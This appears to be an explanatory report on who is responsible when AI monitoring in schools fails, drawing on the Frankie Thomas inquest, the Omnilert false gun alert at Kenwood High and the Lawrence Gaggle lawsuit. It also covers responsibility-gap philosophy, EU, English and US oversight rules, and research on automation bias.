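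In *E-safety*, Frankie's mother, Judy Thomas, writes that the school took the absence of alerts as a sign that the system was working. In a school full of teenagers, a working filter should block something on most days, so months without an alert were a sign of a fault. Anyone could have checked by trying to open a page the filter was supposed to block.

Nobody can know whether a working system would have saved her. Henderson notes that some filters check only a page's address for key words, so they might not have blocked the stories about suicide that Frankie read that day on a website where users share their writing. But her searches about self-harm and suicide on the laptop went back to January. According to Leigh Day's *Teenager Frankie Thomas took her own life after reading graphic content online* (2021), an account by the family's lawyers, the inquest heard that a working system would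 have given her parents, the school and mental health services a chance to assess the risk and support her.

Henderson concluded that the school had contributed to the death by failing to provide an effective security system, to monitor Frankie's use of the iPad and to supervise her outside lessons. She also criticised the website's policies on removing unsuitable stories and the government's guidance to schools. The Independent's *Parents warn Government against e-safety complacency after daughter's suicide* quotes her description of an "enormous and systemic failure on the part of the school". She did not single out any member of staff in her formal conclusion. Leigh Day says she found that there had been "no agreement as to who was responsible". According to 1COR's *Coroner recommends minimum standards for effective online safeguards for schools* (2021), she also found that the case engaged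 Frankie's right to life under the European Convention on Human Rights. But a coroner's role is to establish how somebody died, and does not include deciding whether anyone is liable in civil or criminal law.

The school took about a year to repair the system fully. Staff now receive alerts every day, tell one another who is dealing with each one, and find the student within seven minutes on average. A technician tests the filter by trying to open blocked sites.

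People outside the school were slower to accept that checking was their job. *Frankie Thomas* (2022), an article in the education magazine Tes, reports that Ofsted, the English schools inspectorate, rated the school "good" in 2019 without mentioning Frankie's death. Ofsted later told her parents that it had no plans for inspectors to test filters, and said that it visits schools too seldom to ensure that filters work. The education secretary, Nadhim Zahawi (2022), replied to the coroner that the choice of filter was "rightly a matter for individual schools", and that governing bodies had to ensure that suitable systems were in place. The government has since changed its guidance. According to the Children's Commissioner, Frankie's parents want schools to be legally required to test these systems regularly and keep records, as they do with fire alarms.

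### An alert that staff had already cancelled

Baltimore County's public schools use Omnilert, a system that checks security-camera images for objects that look like guns. On the evening of 20 October 2025 it flagged Taki Allen, a 16-year-old who was eating a bag of chips outside Kenwood High School after football practice. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives a timeline. The alert went out at 7.04 p.m. By 7.06, two of the district's safety managers and an official who worked with the police department had reviewed and cancelled it. At 7.17 the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after school hours. At 7.23 police arrived, pointed guns at Allen and handcuffed him.

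| Who was involved | What they had to go on | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Omnilert's reviewers | The flagged image | Forwarded the alert, according to a lawsuit |
| Two district safety managers and the official from the police department | The alert | Cancelled it within two minutes |
| Principal | A text message with a link to the video | Reported the alert 11 minutes after the cancellation |
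| School police officer | The principal's report | Called the precinct |
| Police officers | A report of a suspicious person with a weapon | Detained Allen at gunpoint |

Maryland's inspector general for education investigated the incident. The Baltimore Banner reports that 15 people received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police. The principal opened the link on a phone, paused the video and enlarged the picture. The investigators found that zooming in on the student's hand could make a user overlook the message that the alert had been cancelled. The principal reported realising this only after watching the video, trying to contact safety staff and speaking to police, who had by then cleared the school grounds.

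Under the district's procedure, only the central safety staff could validate an alert and notify the police. Other staff received alerts "for awareness purposes". But anyone who knew about an alert could call a police officer, so the principal could set off an armed response without having the authority to order one. The cancellation closed the alert in Omnilert but did not stop a separate call to the precinct. According to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*, the inspector general also found that the district loses control of an alert once the police are involved.

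The district told investigators that principals had received in-person training before Omnilert went live. The investigators could not verify this because the district had no attendance logs. They also found that there had been only a few meetings about the alerts and no individual training. Without attendance logs, nobody can say whether the principal ignored the procedure or had never learned it.

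The district first responded by promising that staff would "fully understand and follow established protocols", and school officials said that Omnilert had worked as intended. This put the fault mainly with the staff. The inspector general also recommended changes to how the district handles alerts. The district should review how many people receive them, have everyone view them in the same app instead of by text message, and train its senior staff and the police twice a year. The district accepted the recommendations and said it had retrained all administrators in November 2025.

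The inspector general found no racial bias in the software. Allen's grandfather still believes bias played a part, and asks whether the principal would have called the police if Allen and his teammates had been white. Investigators can't answer that question by examining the software, because the principal decided to call the police after seeing the picture.

Allen and three friends who were with him sued on 17 November 2026. *Omnilert*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents them, lists the defendants as the company Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual school and police officials. The students allege that Omnilert was negligent, that the school system lacked adequate procedures and that the police stopped and searched them unlawfully. They want damages and an order barring the county from using such a system until it has proper ways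 to verify alerts and communicate cancellations.

The group's press release, *Lawyers' Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (2026), also says that the alert put the probability of a gun at 90%, and that officials knew the system regularly produced false alerts. No court has tested these claims. But the inspector general found that fewer than 1% of the thousands of alerts staff had received since 2023 had required a call to the police. If many of those alerts carried scores like 90%, the score was close to useless as a guide to whether a student had a gun.

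### A change of vendor that nobody voted on

The lawsuit in Lawrence, Kansas, is about whether the district should have been monitoring students like this at all. Nine current and former students, some of them student journalists, sued in August 2025, alleging that the district's use of Gaggle violated their constitutional rights to free expression and against unreasonable searches. Schneider (2026), in *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit*, reports that administrators had agreed to exempt student journalists from the monitoring, but the students allege this never happened.

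That October the district told the court that it had stopped using Gaggle, but did not mention that it had started using a similar product, ManagedMethods. Lawrence Journal-World's *School district replaces Gaggle with new monitoring software without board vote* (2025) explains how this could happen without a public decision. The elected school board votes on purchases above $20,000, and the new contract cost $14,700. The superintendent said the change saved about $38,700 a year, which implies that Gaggle had cost around $53,400. A spending rule therefore determined whether the board would vote on monitoring. The board's president said that members had been kept informed and that the administration had the authority to make the choice. That seems to be true, so the public lost its chance to object even though no one broke the purchasing rule.

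Student journalists asked for contracts and internal messages about the switch. The district did not supply them for months, and it wanted almost $13,000 to process the requests. In November 2025 the students added complaints under the state's open records law to their lawsuit.

In April 2026, Judge Kathryn Vratil gave the district until the end of the week to reply properly to the plaintiffs' record requests, according to The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence school district must answer record requests from plaintiffs*. She has also ruled that changing vendor did not release the district from the lawsuit, because it had not otherwise "ceased or altered" the disputed conduct. However, she removed the board from the case because it is not legally separate from the district. She also removed two high school administrators, who the district had argued were protected by qualified immunity. This doctrine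 shields American public employees from liability unless they violate clearly established constitutional rights, and few such rights may exist for new technology. Vratil also dismissed the claims of students who had graduated, because the district no longer monitored them. A lawsuit can easily outlast a student's time at school, so a district that delays may see some claims dismissed.

In June Judge Vratil ruled that the district had not acted in good faith over the records. Lawrence Journal-World's *Federal judge orders Lawrence school district to pay attorney fees to students* reports that the superintendent explained the district was worried about students' privacy, the unusual breadth of the requests and their effect on the lawsuit. Vratil pointed out that the law allows agencies to redact sensitive details. She called the district's response "drawn out, hollow and perplexing", and found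 evidence that officials had been concerned with managing public perception. In July she ordered the district to pay the students $112,425 in legal fees and $1,055 in costs. At the end of September 2026 the case was ongoing, with a jury trial due in January 2027. No court has yet decided whether the monitoring itself was lawful.

### Can a machine leave nobody responsible?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that some machines can cause harm for which it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible. He held that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about how it will behave and have enough control over it. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer is usually responsible if it does not work as described, and the operator if they use it in a way the instructions forbid. But a machine that keeps learning can behave in ways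 that neither could have predicted. Matthias concluded that society must either do without such machines or accept that nobody will be responsible for some of the harm they cause.

Neither Frankie Thomas's school nor the Lawrence district had this problem. The school's filter behaved in a way people could understand, and someone could have found the fault in a minute. In Lawrence, people chose the software, replaced it and withheld the records.

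Kenwood comes closer, because nobody could have predicted that this picture of a student would trigger an alert. But the district could easily have predicted false alerts, since almost none of the thousands of alerts it had already received had needed the police. It could have made sure that a principal could see when staff had cancelled an alert, without knowing which picture would trigger the next one.

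Critics of Matthias think this kind of answer can generally be given. People decide to use a machine despite knowing that it will make mistakes, and they can answer for that decision even if they could not foresee a particular mistake. Similarly, a dog's owner can be at fault for leaving the gate open even if she had no idea that the dog would bite the postman that day.

Daniel Tigard defends a version of this view in *There is no techno-responsibility gap* (2021). He argues that holding someone responsible covers several practices, such as asking for their reasons, criticising their character and imposing a penalty. Even when one of these makes no sense, another may. For example, it might be unfair to punish the Kenwood principal but fair to ask why the principal did not wait for the safety staff to reply. In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), Peter Königs challenges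 those who believe in gaps to specify when one occurs and explain why it would be so bad. People already live with accidents for which nobody is to blame. If a careful school suffers a freak failure, the injured student may need compensation more than someone to blame.

The argument from choice is convincing for Kenwood and Lawrence, where institutions decided what to buy and how to use it. It is less convincing when a school has little choice or cannot find out what it is choosing. Lawrence says it needs monitoring software to comply with federal law, and the Australian school's supplier refused to explain how its AI made decisions. In such cases, some of the responsibility belongs to the lawmakers who required the software or the company that kept its workings secret, though a parent may find them harder to reach than the head teacher.

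Holding an institution responsible can also take money from the people it serves, a cost that philosophers' examples tend to leave out. The officials who delayed the records need not pay any of the $113,480 that Lawrence has to pay. Unless insurance covers it, that sum will come from money meant for educating students.

### When many people each do a little

In 1980, the political scientist Dennis Thompson described "the problem of many hands". So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. In one version of the problem, outsiders can't discover who did what. In the other, they know who did what, but nobody did enough wrong to deserve the blame for the whole outcome. *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands* (2015), by van de Poel, Royakkers and Zwart, concentrates on the second version,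 in which a group is responsible for something although no individual member is.

Eight days after the Kenwood incident, the district published a timeline of who did what. Deciding who was answerable was harder, because most of the people involved had some excuse. The safety staff had done their job correctly in two minutes. The principal may not have seen the cancellation, the school officer relied on the principal, and the officers who came had heard that somebody had a weapon. This last excuse is limited, because even a real report of a weapon does not justify everything an officer might do. A court will have to decide whether these officers acted lawfully.

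Sending an alert to more people can help catch an error, but it also means that more people must receive the correction. At Kenwood, one recipient noticed that the alert was wrong, and the harm came through another who did not know about the error.

At Stepping Stones, several people depended on a check that apparently nobody made. The teacher relied on the software, the business manager on what he had heard about it, and the school on an IT company. The inspectors judged the school's safeguarding effective. Each could point to somebody else who seemed better placed to know.

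Thompson argued that when many people contribute to a failure, officials should still be judged individually by what they did or failed to do, which can include failing to supervise others. He rejected the habit of blaming either whoever is at the top or the whole organisation. By his standard, a teacher who wrongly trusted the filter has a good excuse, but a school leader who never gave anyone the job of testing it has a weaker one. The leader needed no technical knowledge to ask who was responsible for the filter.

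### Blaming the nearest person

When many people contribute to a failure, all of them may escape blame, but one person can also get too much of it. Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies technology, calls such a person a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failure, protecting the technology and the company behind it. Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Public accounts of both stressed the operators' errors more than the design of the systems they were struggling to understand.

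The philosopher John Danaher suggested in 2016 why scapegoating might become more common as machines do more. People who have suffered harm want to see someone punished, and if no one deserves it, they may choose a scapegoat.

In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road with her bicycle in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, whose job was to take over if the software failed, had been looking at her phone. American accident investigators named her distraction as the probable cause, but they also criticised Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its drivers ineffectively and doing too little about automation complacency. The autumn before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew of its test cars from two people to one. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, which settled with members of Herzberg's family. The driver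 pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

She was partly to blame, because she could have watched the road and braked. But Uber had given one person a job that experiments on complacency show people do badly, and she alone faced criminal charges after the crash.

The Kenwood principal is in some ways a better example of Elish's idea. The principal did not choose the software, the list of recipients or how a cancellation appeared on a phone. Retraining staff to follow the procedure also treats the incident as a human mistake, although the software had mistaken an ordinary student for a gunman. Still, the principal had more control than the phrase "crumple zone" suggests, because nothing in the system required a call to the school's officer. The principal has not taken all the blame either. The inspector general criticised how the district sent out alerts,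 and the students are suing the company and the county as well as individuals.

The other two cases do not fit the theory of scapegoating at all. Henderson could have blamed the music teacher, one of the few people known to have been watching Frankie's screen, but she blamed the school. In Lawrence, the two administrators left the case and the district stayed in it. The theory is a useful warning about what can happen after a failure, but investigators and judges do not always blame the nearest employee.

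### Four different gaps

Much of this disagreement comes from using one phrase for several problems. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), separate four of them:

- A culpability gap exists when nobody deserves blame or punishment for a harm.
- A moral accountability gap exists when the people involved cannot understand or explain to others why something happened.
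- A public accountability gap exists when citizens cannot get an explanation of what a public body has done.
- An active responsibility gap exists when people who design or use a system do not know their duties to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to carry them out.

They argue that these gaps can have organisational and legal causes as well as technical ones, which suits the school cases well.

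Frankie Thomas's school had an active responsibility gap. Nobody there seems to have understood that making sure the filter worked was their job, and the school should have found that out before she came to harm. This gap is the most important of the four for a school that wants to prevent another failure, because the other three concern what people can say or do after one.

The students in Lawrence wanted to know when and why the district had changed its software. Any official involved could have told them, and the district could have handed over the contracts and messages. The software did not create Lawrence's public accountability gap, although people sometimes assume that a public body cannot explain its use of AI because the AI is too complicated.

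The moral accountability gap at Kenwood was partly due to the technology. A company spokesperson said that the lighting on the chip bag and other problems with the image had made the bag look like a gun. Allen disagreed when he saw the picture. The inspector general attributed the alert to the position and movement of Allen's hand. Both could have contributed, but Allen still has no settled account of why the system flagged him as having a gun. A security guard who had made the same mistake could at least have told him what she thought she saw, although people are not always right about their own reasons.

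Whether Kenwood also had a culpability gap depends on facts that may come out in court. If the principal had received no useful training and the phone did hide the cancellation, the principal may deserve little blame. That would not excuse whoever decided that principals should receive alerts in that form, if they knew or should have known of the danger. The person who made that decision does not appear in the district's timeline, which begins with the alert.

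To remedy this, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose designing systems that respond to the reasons that matter to people, and whose results can be traced to at least one person who understands both the system and their own responsibility for it. Stepping Stones would have failed the second requirement on any day in the months before Frankie died, and asking staff to name that person would have revealed the failure.

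### Clear responsibility that nobody enforces

A true responsibility gap exists only if no person or institution had both a duty to prevent the harm and a reasonable chance of doing so. More often, somebody had both but nobody makes them answer for it. Lawmakers might close a true gap by making someone pay for the harm whether or not they were at fault. But when responsibility is already clear, another rule assigning it will achieve little unless somebody checks that people follow it.

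Frankie Thomas's death did not expose a true responsibility gap, because government guidance already told schools to have suitable filters and monitoring, and Henderson easily identified the school's failures. It was unclear who in the school held this duty, but its leaders could have settled that by giving one person the job. Enforcement was the larger failure. Inspectors missed the broken filter both shortly before her death and a year after it. The coroner could require the education secretary to reply within 56 days but could not make him act. In Bovens's terms, the school had to explain itself to a forum that could ask questions and pass judgement but had little power to impose consequences.

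At Kenwood the district was responsible for its own alert procedure, so there was no real gap in responsibility at that level either. There may be a small gap around the original error, if Omnilert took reasonable care and the software misread an unusual picture. But the error harmed Allen only because it went beyond the safety staff's screens and armed police responded to it, after those staff had recognised the mistake. People had designed every step between the misreading and the police response. The inspector general has made recommendations, but only the lawsuit, now a few weeks old, could make anyone pay compensation.

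Lawrence is the clearest example of how hard it can be to enforce a responsibility that nobody disputes. Kansas law required the district to answer requests for records, and the district knew who had asked. It still took a federal judge's order and more than $100,000 of lawyers' work to get teenagers an answer about software that was reading their documents, and most students who want to know why a program flagged them will not have lawyers.

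## Laws and rules that require human oversight

A rule that requires human oversight protects students only if somebody knows they are the overseer, has the means to do the job and has to show that they can do it. EU rules describe the abilities an overseer needs in the most detail, but they do not apply yet and probably do not cover software that scans students' messages for signs of self-harm. English rules are better at naming the person responsible. American federal law requires schools to monitor students online without requiring anyone in particular to supervise the software.

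### What the AI Act asks of an overseer

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. It splits responsibility for overseeing them between the provider, usually the company that makes the system, and the deployer, such as a university that uses it. As the European Commission's *Article 14* sets out, the provider has to supply the system in a form that enables its overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

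- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop the system safely.

The AI Act is unusual in naming a psychological tendency, automation bias, but it only requires providers to make awareness of it possible. A company could argue that a warning on the screen is enough, although such a warning made no difference in one of Skitka's experiments. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias, and that the awareness requirement will be hard to enforce. A lecturer with 150 recordings to review may also know about automation bias but not have time to check each recording carefully.

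The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a deployer to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". A university might well break this rule if it told lecturers to review proctoring flags but let only an integrity office dismiss the flags. It is less clear whether giving lecturers no time for the reviews would also break the rule, because the article does not mention time. A court would have to decide whether time counts as support.

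Deployers must also tell people when a high-risk system makes, or helps make, decisions about them. They must keep the system's logs for at least six months, which would let an investigator compare what the software flagged with what the reviewer did. A deployer must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities if it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions.

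Article 14 usually requires at least two qualified people to separately confirm a remote biometric identification, such as a face picked out in a crowd, before anyone acts on it, but one person is enough for a proctoring flag.

### Which school software is high-risk

The Act lists four educational uses as high-risk: deciding who gets into a school or course, evaluating what students have learned, assessing what level of education a person should receive, and monitoring students for prohibited behaviour during tests. The last of these covers exam proctoring software.

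Scanning messages for self-harm does not fit any of the four categories on the education list. The examples in the European Commission's *Education and vocational training* do not mention it, but they do include software that monitors corridors and cafeterias and alerts staff to bullying. That software is outside the list because it has nothing to do with tests or academic performance, and message scanning seems to be outside it for the same reason. The Commission says it is concerned that AI in education can determine the course of a person's life and their ability to earn a living, which explains why the list concentrates on admissions and exams. But the result is odd, since a competent overseer is required for a system that looks for hidden notes in an exam but not for one that looks for suicidal students.

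Other parts of the Act could cover some school monitoring. A camera system that identifies people by their faces could count as high-risk biometric identification. The Act also bans AI that infers students' emotions from biometric data such as facial expressions, except for medical or safety reasons. This ban should rule out some of the attention scoring that American schools can buy. Neither provision covers software that only reads what a student types.

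AI-writing detectors are harder to classify. The Commission regards software that checks homework for plagiarism against a database as outside the rule on tests, because students write homework unsupervised and the software does not watch them. A detector used on homework probably falls outside the rule too. A student could still argue that a detector whose score lowers a grade is evaluating what the student has learned.

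The Commission also gives an example of exam software that falls outside the high-risk rules. If a human proctor suspects a student and then asks an AI system to confirm or deny the suspicion, the Commission treats the system as only improving the result of "a previously completed human activity". Forming a suspicion first may reduce anchoring, but the proctor has not completed the judgement if they need the system to settle the question.

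### A postponement to December 2027

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force six days earlier postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules for the listed uses now apply from 2 December 2027. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that education is among the areas affected. Articles 14 and 26 therefore do not bind any school or university until December 2027.

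The preamble to the amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives the reasons. Technical standards for high-risk systems and national arrangements for assessing those systems were both late, which made compliance harder than lawmakers had expected.

The amendment also weakened a duty that covers all AI systems, not just high-risk ones. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI had a sufficient level of "AI literacy", but now they have to take measures to support its development. Smaller organisations had found the old duty burdensome. For a European school that scans messages for self-harm, the literacy duty may be the only one in the Act that concerns the person reading the alerts, and a short online course might well satisfy it.

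### When a decision counts as human

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already applies to schools. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises or the person has explicitly agreed to. The article also does not apply if a person makes the decision, but guidance that European data protection regulators adopted in 2018 requires that person's involvement to be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result.

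In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A lender had refused somebody a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German company. SCHUFA refused to disclose how it weighted the information behind the score, and argued that only the lender made decisions. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost every case. If only the lender's refusal had counted as a decision, the applicant would have had little protection, because the lender could not explain the score and SCHUFA would not have had to.

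The same reasoning could apply to a university that penalises nearly every student whose essay scores above 80% on an AI-writing detector. A lecturer may sign each letter, but if the signature almost always follows the score, a court might find that the detector made the decision. The ruling sets no threshold for how often a person must disagree with a score before the decision counts as human, and an excellent detector would also produce a high rate of agreement. The university would do better to show what else the lecturer looked at.

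Article 22 is less useful for self-harm alerts. Referring a student to a counsellor may not be significant enough for the article to apply, and when the police or a hospital detain a student, people have usually made a further decision after the alert. The article also does not protect a student whose message the software failed to flag.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote Britain's version of the article. It defines a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in making it. This puts the regulators' test into law, but schools will still have to work out what "meaningful" requires of a teacher who has five minutes to review an alert.

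### England's named leader and yearly review

Schools in England have more specific rules in *Keeping children safe in education*, the Department for Education's child protection guidance, whose 2026 edition came into force on 1 September. The education secretary, Phillipson (2026), told Parliament that all schools and colleges "must have regard" to it, which in practice means following it unless they have a good reason not to.

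The previous edition of the Keeping Children Safe in Education guidance told governing bodies to review their filtering and monitoring systems regularly. They must now ensure a review at least once every academic year, according to *KCSiE 2026*, a comparison of the two editions by the law firm Browne Jacobson. The member of the senior leadership team responsible for filtering and monitoring must carry it out, with support from IT staff and the designated safeguarding lead. *Keeping Children Safe in Education 2026* (2026), by the online safety charity SWGfL, notes that schools can therefore no longer leave the matter to a technical team or an outside company. Schools must also record their checks on the filter.

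The Department for Education's *Filtering and monitoring* standard divides the work in more detail. Governors have overall responsibility, and one of them must be named alongside the senior leader. Senior leaders buy the systems and write down what the school blocks and why. The safeguarding lead checks reports and responds to concerns, and IT staff or contractors maintain the systems. Whoever tests the filter logs the date, their name, what they tested and what happened as a result. Schools must also repeat the review when they introduce new devices, change the network or identify a new risk.

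Frankie Thomas's school would have failed almost every part of this standard, but the standard also has a gap relevant to her case. It suggests an online tool for checking that the filter blocks, "as a minimum", illegal images of child abuse, unlawful terrorist content and adult content. A filter could pass that test and still let through stories about suicide, so a school would have to decide for itself to test for those.

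Schools in England do not have to use monitoring software. The standard requires a monitoring plan, with weekly reports of incidents and immediate reports of serious ones, but a school can rely partly on network logs and on adults watching screens. It can add software if its review identifies a need. UK Safer Internet Centre's *Appropriate Filtering and Monitoring* (2026) also requires a school with a monitoring system to have enough staff with enough safeguarding expertise to review alerts and act on them. Neither document specifies how many staff are enough.

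### What English rules expect of classroom teachers

In England, the safeguarding lead deals with alerts, so classroom teachers have different duties. They have to read part one of the guidance and follow the school's safeguarding procedures. When students are using devices in a room with them, teachers should watch what the students are doing, whether or not the school has monitoring software. They should report any safeguarding concern to the safeguarding lead.

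Under the standard, teachers must also report unsuitable material that they can open themselves, failures in the filtering software, abbreviations or misspellings that get past it, and restrictions that get in the way of teaching. They should also report when they are teaching a topic likely to cause unusual activity in the logs, so that the safeguarding lead knows why, for example, thirty students have searched for the same drug.

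This is a more sensible division of work than in the many American schools where teachers follow up alerts themselves. Teachers do what software cannot, and alerts go to somebody trained in child protection. A busy teacher may still stop watching the pupils, however. Under the standard, schools should record what they did about each incident and the outcome, which would help them work out how many alerts were justified. But they are not asked to read any of the messages that the software classed as harmless, so a school could comply fully without finding out what its software misses.

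Eduverse's *England — Keeping children safe in education 2026 (online safety chapter)*, a guide for education companies, names Ofsted and the Independent Schools Inspectorate as the bodies that inspect against the guidance. The Department for Education can also intervene in a failing school. None of them can enforce the guidance directly against a software company, which is affected only through what schools require in their contracts. Unless Ofsted has changed its position on testing filters, inspectors will mostly check whether a school has records of its own tests.

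### What American law requires schools to monitor

The Children's Internet Protection Act (CIPA), which Congress passed in 2000, applies to schools that take federal discounts on internet access or internal networks. These schools must certify that they use a filter against obscene images, child sexual abuse images and other images harmful to minors. They also need an internet safety policy that includes "monitoring the online activities of minors", and must hold at least one public meeting about it before adopting it.

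Companies that sell monitoring software rely on the Children's Internet Protection Act (CIPA) to justify it. In a reply included in an article published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the chief of staff of Lightspeed Systems said that monitoring school devices to keep students safe is "required by federal law" under CIPA. The Lawrence school district has defended its software in the same way.

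The Children's Internet Protection Act (CIPA) requires some monitoring, but it does not define the word or mention software that reads students' documents, and the filter it requires is for images, not writing about suicide. Congress also included a disclaimer that nothing in the Act requires schools to track the internet use of any identifiable child or adult, which is what software does when it sends a named student's sentence to a counsellor. The disclaimer does not forbid tracking, so a school may still choose to do it. But a school could make a good case that teachers who watch screens in class, as English schools expect, are already doing the monitoring that CIPA requires. In 2022 Senators Elizabeth Warren and Ed Markey called on the Federal Communications Commission, which administers the internet discounts tied to the Act, to clarify what "monitoring" means.

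CIPA has no rules on who must read an alert, what training they need or whether they can overrule it. Schools certify their own compliance, and a school that knowingly violates its certification may have to repay its discounts. Parents and students may struggle to check even what the software looks for. The Knight Institute sued the Grapevine-Colleyville school district in Texas for information about its monitoring after the district refused a records request. The district argued that disclosing the words and websites it monitors or blocks would expose its network to security threats.

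State laws have tended to address privacy and reporting more than the quality of human review. An Ohio law that took effect in October 2024 restricted monitoring of school-issued devices. It made exceptions for threats to life or safety and for compliance with federal funding rules, but as passed it required schools to tell parents within 72 hours if staff looked at a student's device under one of the exceptions. Prompt notice gives parents a chance to correct a mistake, an outside check that CIPA lacks. Tennessee's law on threats of mass violence, by contrast, leaves staff little room for judgement.

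### Testing whether an overseer can do the job

An organisation can easily produce documents that appear to show human oversight. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article for privacy professionals, reports that companies often point to an organisational chart when asked to prove they have competent overseers. The chart identifies who would be blamed for a missed error but doesn't show whether that person could have caught it.

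*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive trials of whether oversight works. A checklist might cover whether the proctoring software has an override button and whether the lecturer attended a training session. Her university could pass that test but fail a trial in which she reviewed recordings with known errors in the flags and testers counted how many errors she corrected and how many correct flags she dismissed.

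Gaube and colleagues favour judging oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. They warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. A checklist could easily miss this problem, because there would be a named person with a training certificate and an override button.

There is little evidence that oversight rules have changed what supervisors do. Nobody can yet measure the effect of the AI Act's duties, and English schools are only in their first term with the compulsory yearly review. Since July 2023, a New York City law has required employers to publish yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools, but only if a tool replaces human discretion or substantially assists it. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) found published audits from only 18 of 391 employers.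 An employer that thinks its recruiters still make the decisions can conclude that the law does not apply, and outsiders cannot tell whether it is right. A rule that depends on how much a human does may therefore give organisations a reason to exaggerate the human's role.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green makes a more basic objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies and found three approaches. Some policies restrict decisions made solely by a machine, as Article 22 does, some insist that officials keep the discretion to override the machine, and others require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that organisations can satisfy the first with superficial human involvement, and that people with the power to override a machine often use that power badly. He also argues that there is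 little evidence that the usual ways of making oversight meaningful, such as giving people explanations, work.

He argues that such policies can do more harm than no policy. An agency that would hesitate to use a faulty algorithm without supervision may adopt it because a person will check the results. If that person cannot check them well, the public is subject to the faulty algorithm and has a false sense of security, and the agency and vendor can blame the person when something goes wrong. ProctorU's cheaper service shows how this might happen in education, since it depended on reviews that instructors seldom did.

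Green would replace these policies with what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then review the plan, and the agency could go ahead only with approval. In Lawrence, that would have meant a public debate before the district changed its monitoring software.

The best argument for oversight rules is that people fail at oversight under particular conditions, and a rule can require better ones. The Allegheny County screeners, who could check the records themselves, often resisted faulty scores. Rules that made schools give reviewers that kind of access, along with time and authority, would require something people have shown they can do. Article 26 already requires some of this. Human oversight also gives students somebody to explain things to. A reviewer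 who misses most false flags may still listen to a student who says that the alarming sentence came from a short story.

Gaube and colleagues add that oversight can go beyond one person checking one output at a time. Other people can look for patterns across many decisions and have the system redesigned or retrained. They might notice that most of a school's false alerts come from English homework, even though no single teacher has seen enough of them to tell.

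These replies weaken Green's claim that people cannot do the job, but they do not answer his worry that oversight creates a false sense of security. A school that gives its overseers no time can still tell parents that a trained person reviews every alert. Green does not object to human oversight when evidence shows it works, so the remaining disagreement is mostly about who must produce that evidence and when. He would require it before an agency starts using the software. Neither Article 26 nor the English standard requires a school to show before then that its staff can catch the software's mistakes.

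## What keeps a human supervisor effective

Researchers have tested several ways to make supervisors better at catching a machine's errors. Most of the trials were small, and none involved school staff. Each remedy also tends to correct one failure but not others, so a school needs to know which failure it wants to prevent.

### Letting trainees experience failures

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) tested whether experiencing automation failures in training works better than being warned about them. Twenty-three engineering students ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an automated aid that raised an alarm, named the fault and recommended a repair when something broke. The students could check the aid's diagnosis by calling up readings themselves.

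The researchers warned all the students that the aid might fail. For about half of them it worked perfectly throughout training. For the rest it stayed silent during two of the ten faults, and the researchers gave them feedback on which faults they had detected.

In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% missed it too, compared with 18% of those who had experienced silent failures in training. When the aid failed silently again three faults later, the gap had almost closed (22% and 18%). The first group seems to have learned as much from one real failure as the second had learned from training, where a failure cannot hurt anyone.

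The aid then named the wrong fault, and 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair. The training made no difference. An earlier experiment by the same laboratory found the opposite pattern. After seeing wrong diagnoses in training, people checked diagnoses more thoroughly but did not watch the system more closely when there was no alarm. People apparently learn to distrust only the specific function that has failed. A counsellor who trains on false alerts may therefore be no better at noticing a distressed student whom the software has not flagged, so she needs practice with both false alerts and missed cases.

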